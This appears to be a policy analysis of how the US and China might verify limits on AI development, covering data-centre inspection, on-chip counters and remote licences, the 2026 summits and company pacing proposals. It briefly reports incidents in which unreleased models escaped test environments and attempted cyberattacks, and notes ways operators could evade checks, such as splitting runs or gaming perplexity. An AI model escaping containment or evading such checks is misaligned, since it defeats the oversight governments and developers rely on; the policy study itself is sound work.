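Governments could begin inspecting data centres without new technology. Inspectors cannot be everywhere all the time, but electricity meters and infrared images can reveal large undeclared sites between visits. These tools cannot show whether a site is training AI models or simulating the climate.

Cloud companies' records can help identify AI training. In tests, software did this with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But if only 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs were AI training, and the software were right 95 percent of the time about each kind, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. About five out of six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works against operators who disguise their jobs.

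A developer can also split a training run among several cloud companies. BLOOM, an openly released language model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. In theory, a developer could report a run of that size as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Cloud companies would have to share information about their customers to detect the split.

#### Checks inside the chip

Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia added the counters for debugging, and software can access them. Other designs would use a separate processor in a sealed case to count operations and erase its secrets if someone broke in. Chips could also need a renewable licence to run. In one version, a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires.

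Ansari argues that such chips need not be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence, like a broken seal at a nuclear plant. A government laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but would be very unlikely to manage thousands. A weakness secretly added during design or manufacturing would be more serious because it could affect every chip produced.

Time is also a problem, with one estimate putting development at 18 months to four years and wide deployment at another four years, or five and a half to eight years in all. A treaty signed in 2027 might have to rely on other checks until the 2030s, by which time China may have its own supply of advanced chips. The methods usable now work best where operators cooperate, and the ones that two distrustful governments would need most are the least ready.

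### The talks of 2026

The two governments had discussed AI before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to new talks between their governments, which officials then planned for September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

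At their summit in Washington that month, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

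A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. An alert system requires much less of its members than a limit on chips would, and governments agreed on a similar alert system within months of the Chernobyl accident. But a government that reports an escaped AI model also tells its rival what the model can do, so it has a reason to delay the report.

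The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

Bessent announced the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first applied this to "any military decisions" and then spoke only of major operations. A rule limited to major operations might not cover a drone that picks its own target. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the pledge will work. It would also be hard to check, because an observer can see a missile launch but not whether a person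 approved it.

None of the three meetings produced a limit on chips, data centres or training runs. The United States tightened its own controls on rented chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and may then settle the tariff cuts and trade truce they left open.

### What the companies propose

By early October 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Goldstein and Salib link these calls to incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks.

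On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its response that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. One company's restraint achieves little while its competitors continue, which is the usual argument for an agreement.

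The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. In mathematical terms,

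perplexity = e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. A better one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful work. Limits on battleships similarly led navies to build cruisers.

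A limit on hardware avoids this problem because nobody has to test the model, but as algorithms improve, the same hardware can train a more capable model each year. An agreement could combine the two measures, counting chips to find out who is able to train a large model and testing the model to find out what it can do.

### Objections and replies

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise. Thorbecke replies that the talks should aim only to show each side what the other fears and how it manages the risk, and that governments should keep them separate from economic competition. Goldstein and Salib instead want to use trade as leverage. Keeping safety talks separate from trade seems feasible for exchanging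 warnings, which requires little of either side. It would be much harder for limits on development, because those limits would themselves affect trade and military power.

Inspection could enable spying, because inspectors who learn what a data centre is doing may also learn how a company builds its models or what an army uses them for. One proposed remedy is a protected area inside each chip, which could confirm how much computing a training run used without revealing the model. Another is a neutral computing centre that both sides trust. Ansari notes that the protection in existing AI chips does not yet cover training runs across many chips. Even a perfected version would involve some trade-off between privacy and proving how the chips were used.

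Remote off-switches in chips would give the few countries that control chip production the power to shut down everyone else's computers. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot shut down a reactor. Some designers of chips with off-switches suggest that most or all of a group of governments should have to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details. The group might also act too slowly in an emergency, and requiring unanimity would give each government a veto.

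Countries with few chips would have little say in a regime built around hardware. To address this, Belfield proposes an agency with a duty to share access and benefits. The agency would face competition from China, which formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Poorer countries may therefore be able to bargain for better terms, but some could choose a Chinese offer with fewer conditions.

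### Which earlier conditions are present

Computing hardware has two features that helped earlier agreements. First, the United States and China hold most of it, and a few factories make nearly all the leading chips, so an initial count would be manageable. Second, each government depends on supplies that the other controls.

Fear of a common danger is growing. Concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the Washington summit, according to *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026). *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a survey in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But AI incidents so far have not changed government policy as much as the oil embargo of 1973 or India's nuclear test did.

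The missile limits of 1972 depended on the United States and the Soviet Union having roughly equal forces and being able to verify each other's compliance. The United States and China are not roughly equal in computing power, and neither can yet verify what the other's chips are doing.

American policy is also unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between making technology deals with China and enforcing the chip controls more strictly, but considers a middle path more likely. A middle path would leave Beijing unsure whether Washington would relax its controls in return for an agreement.
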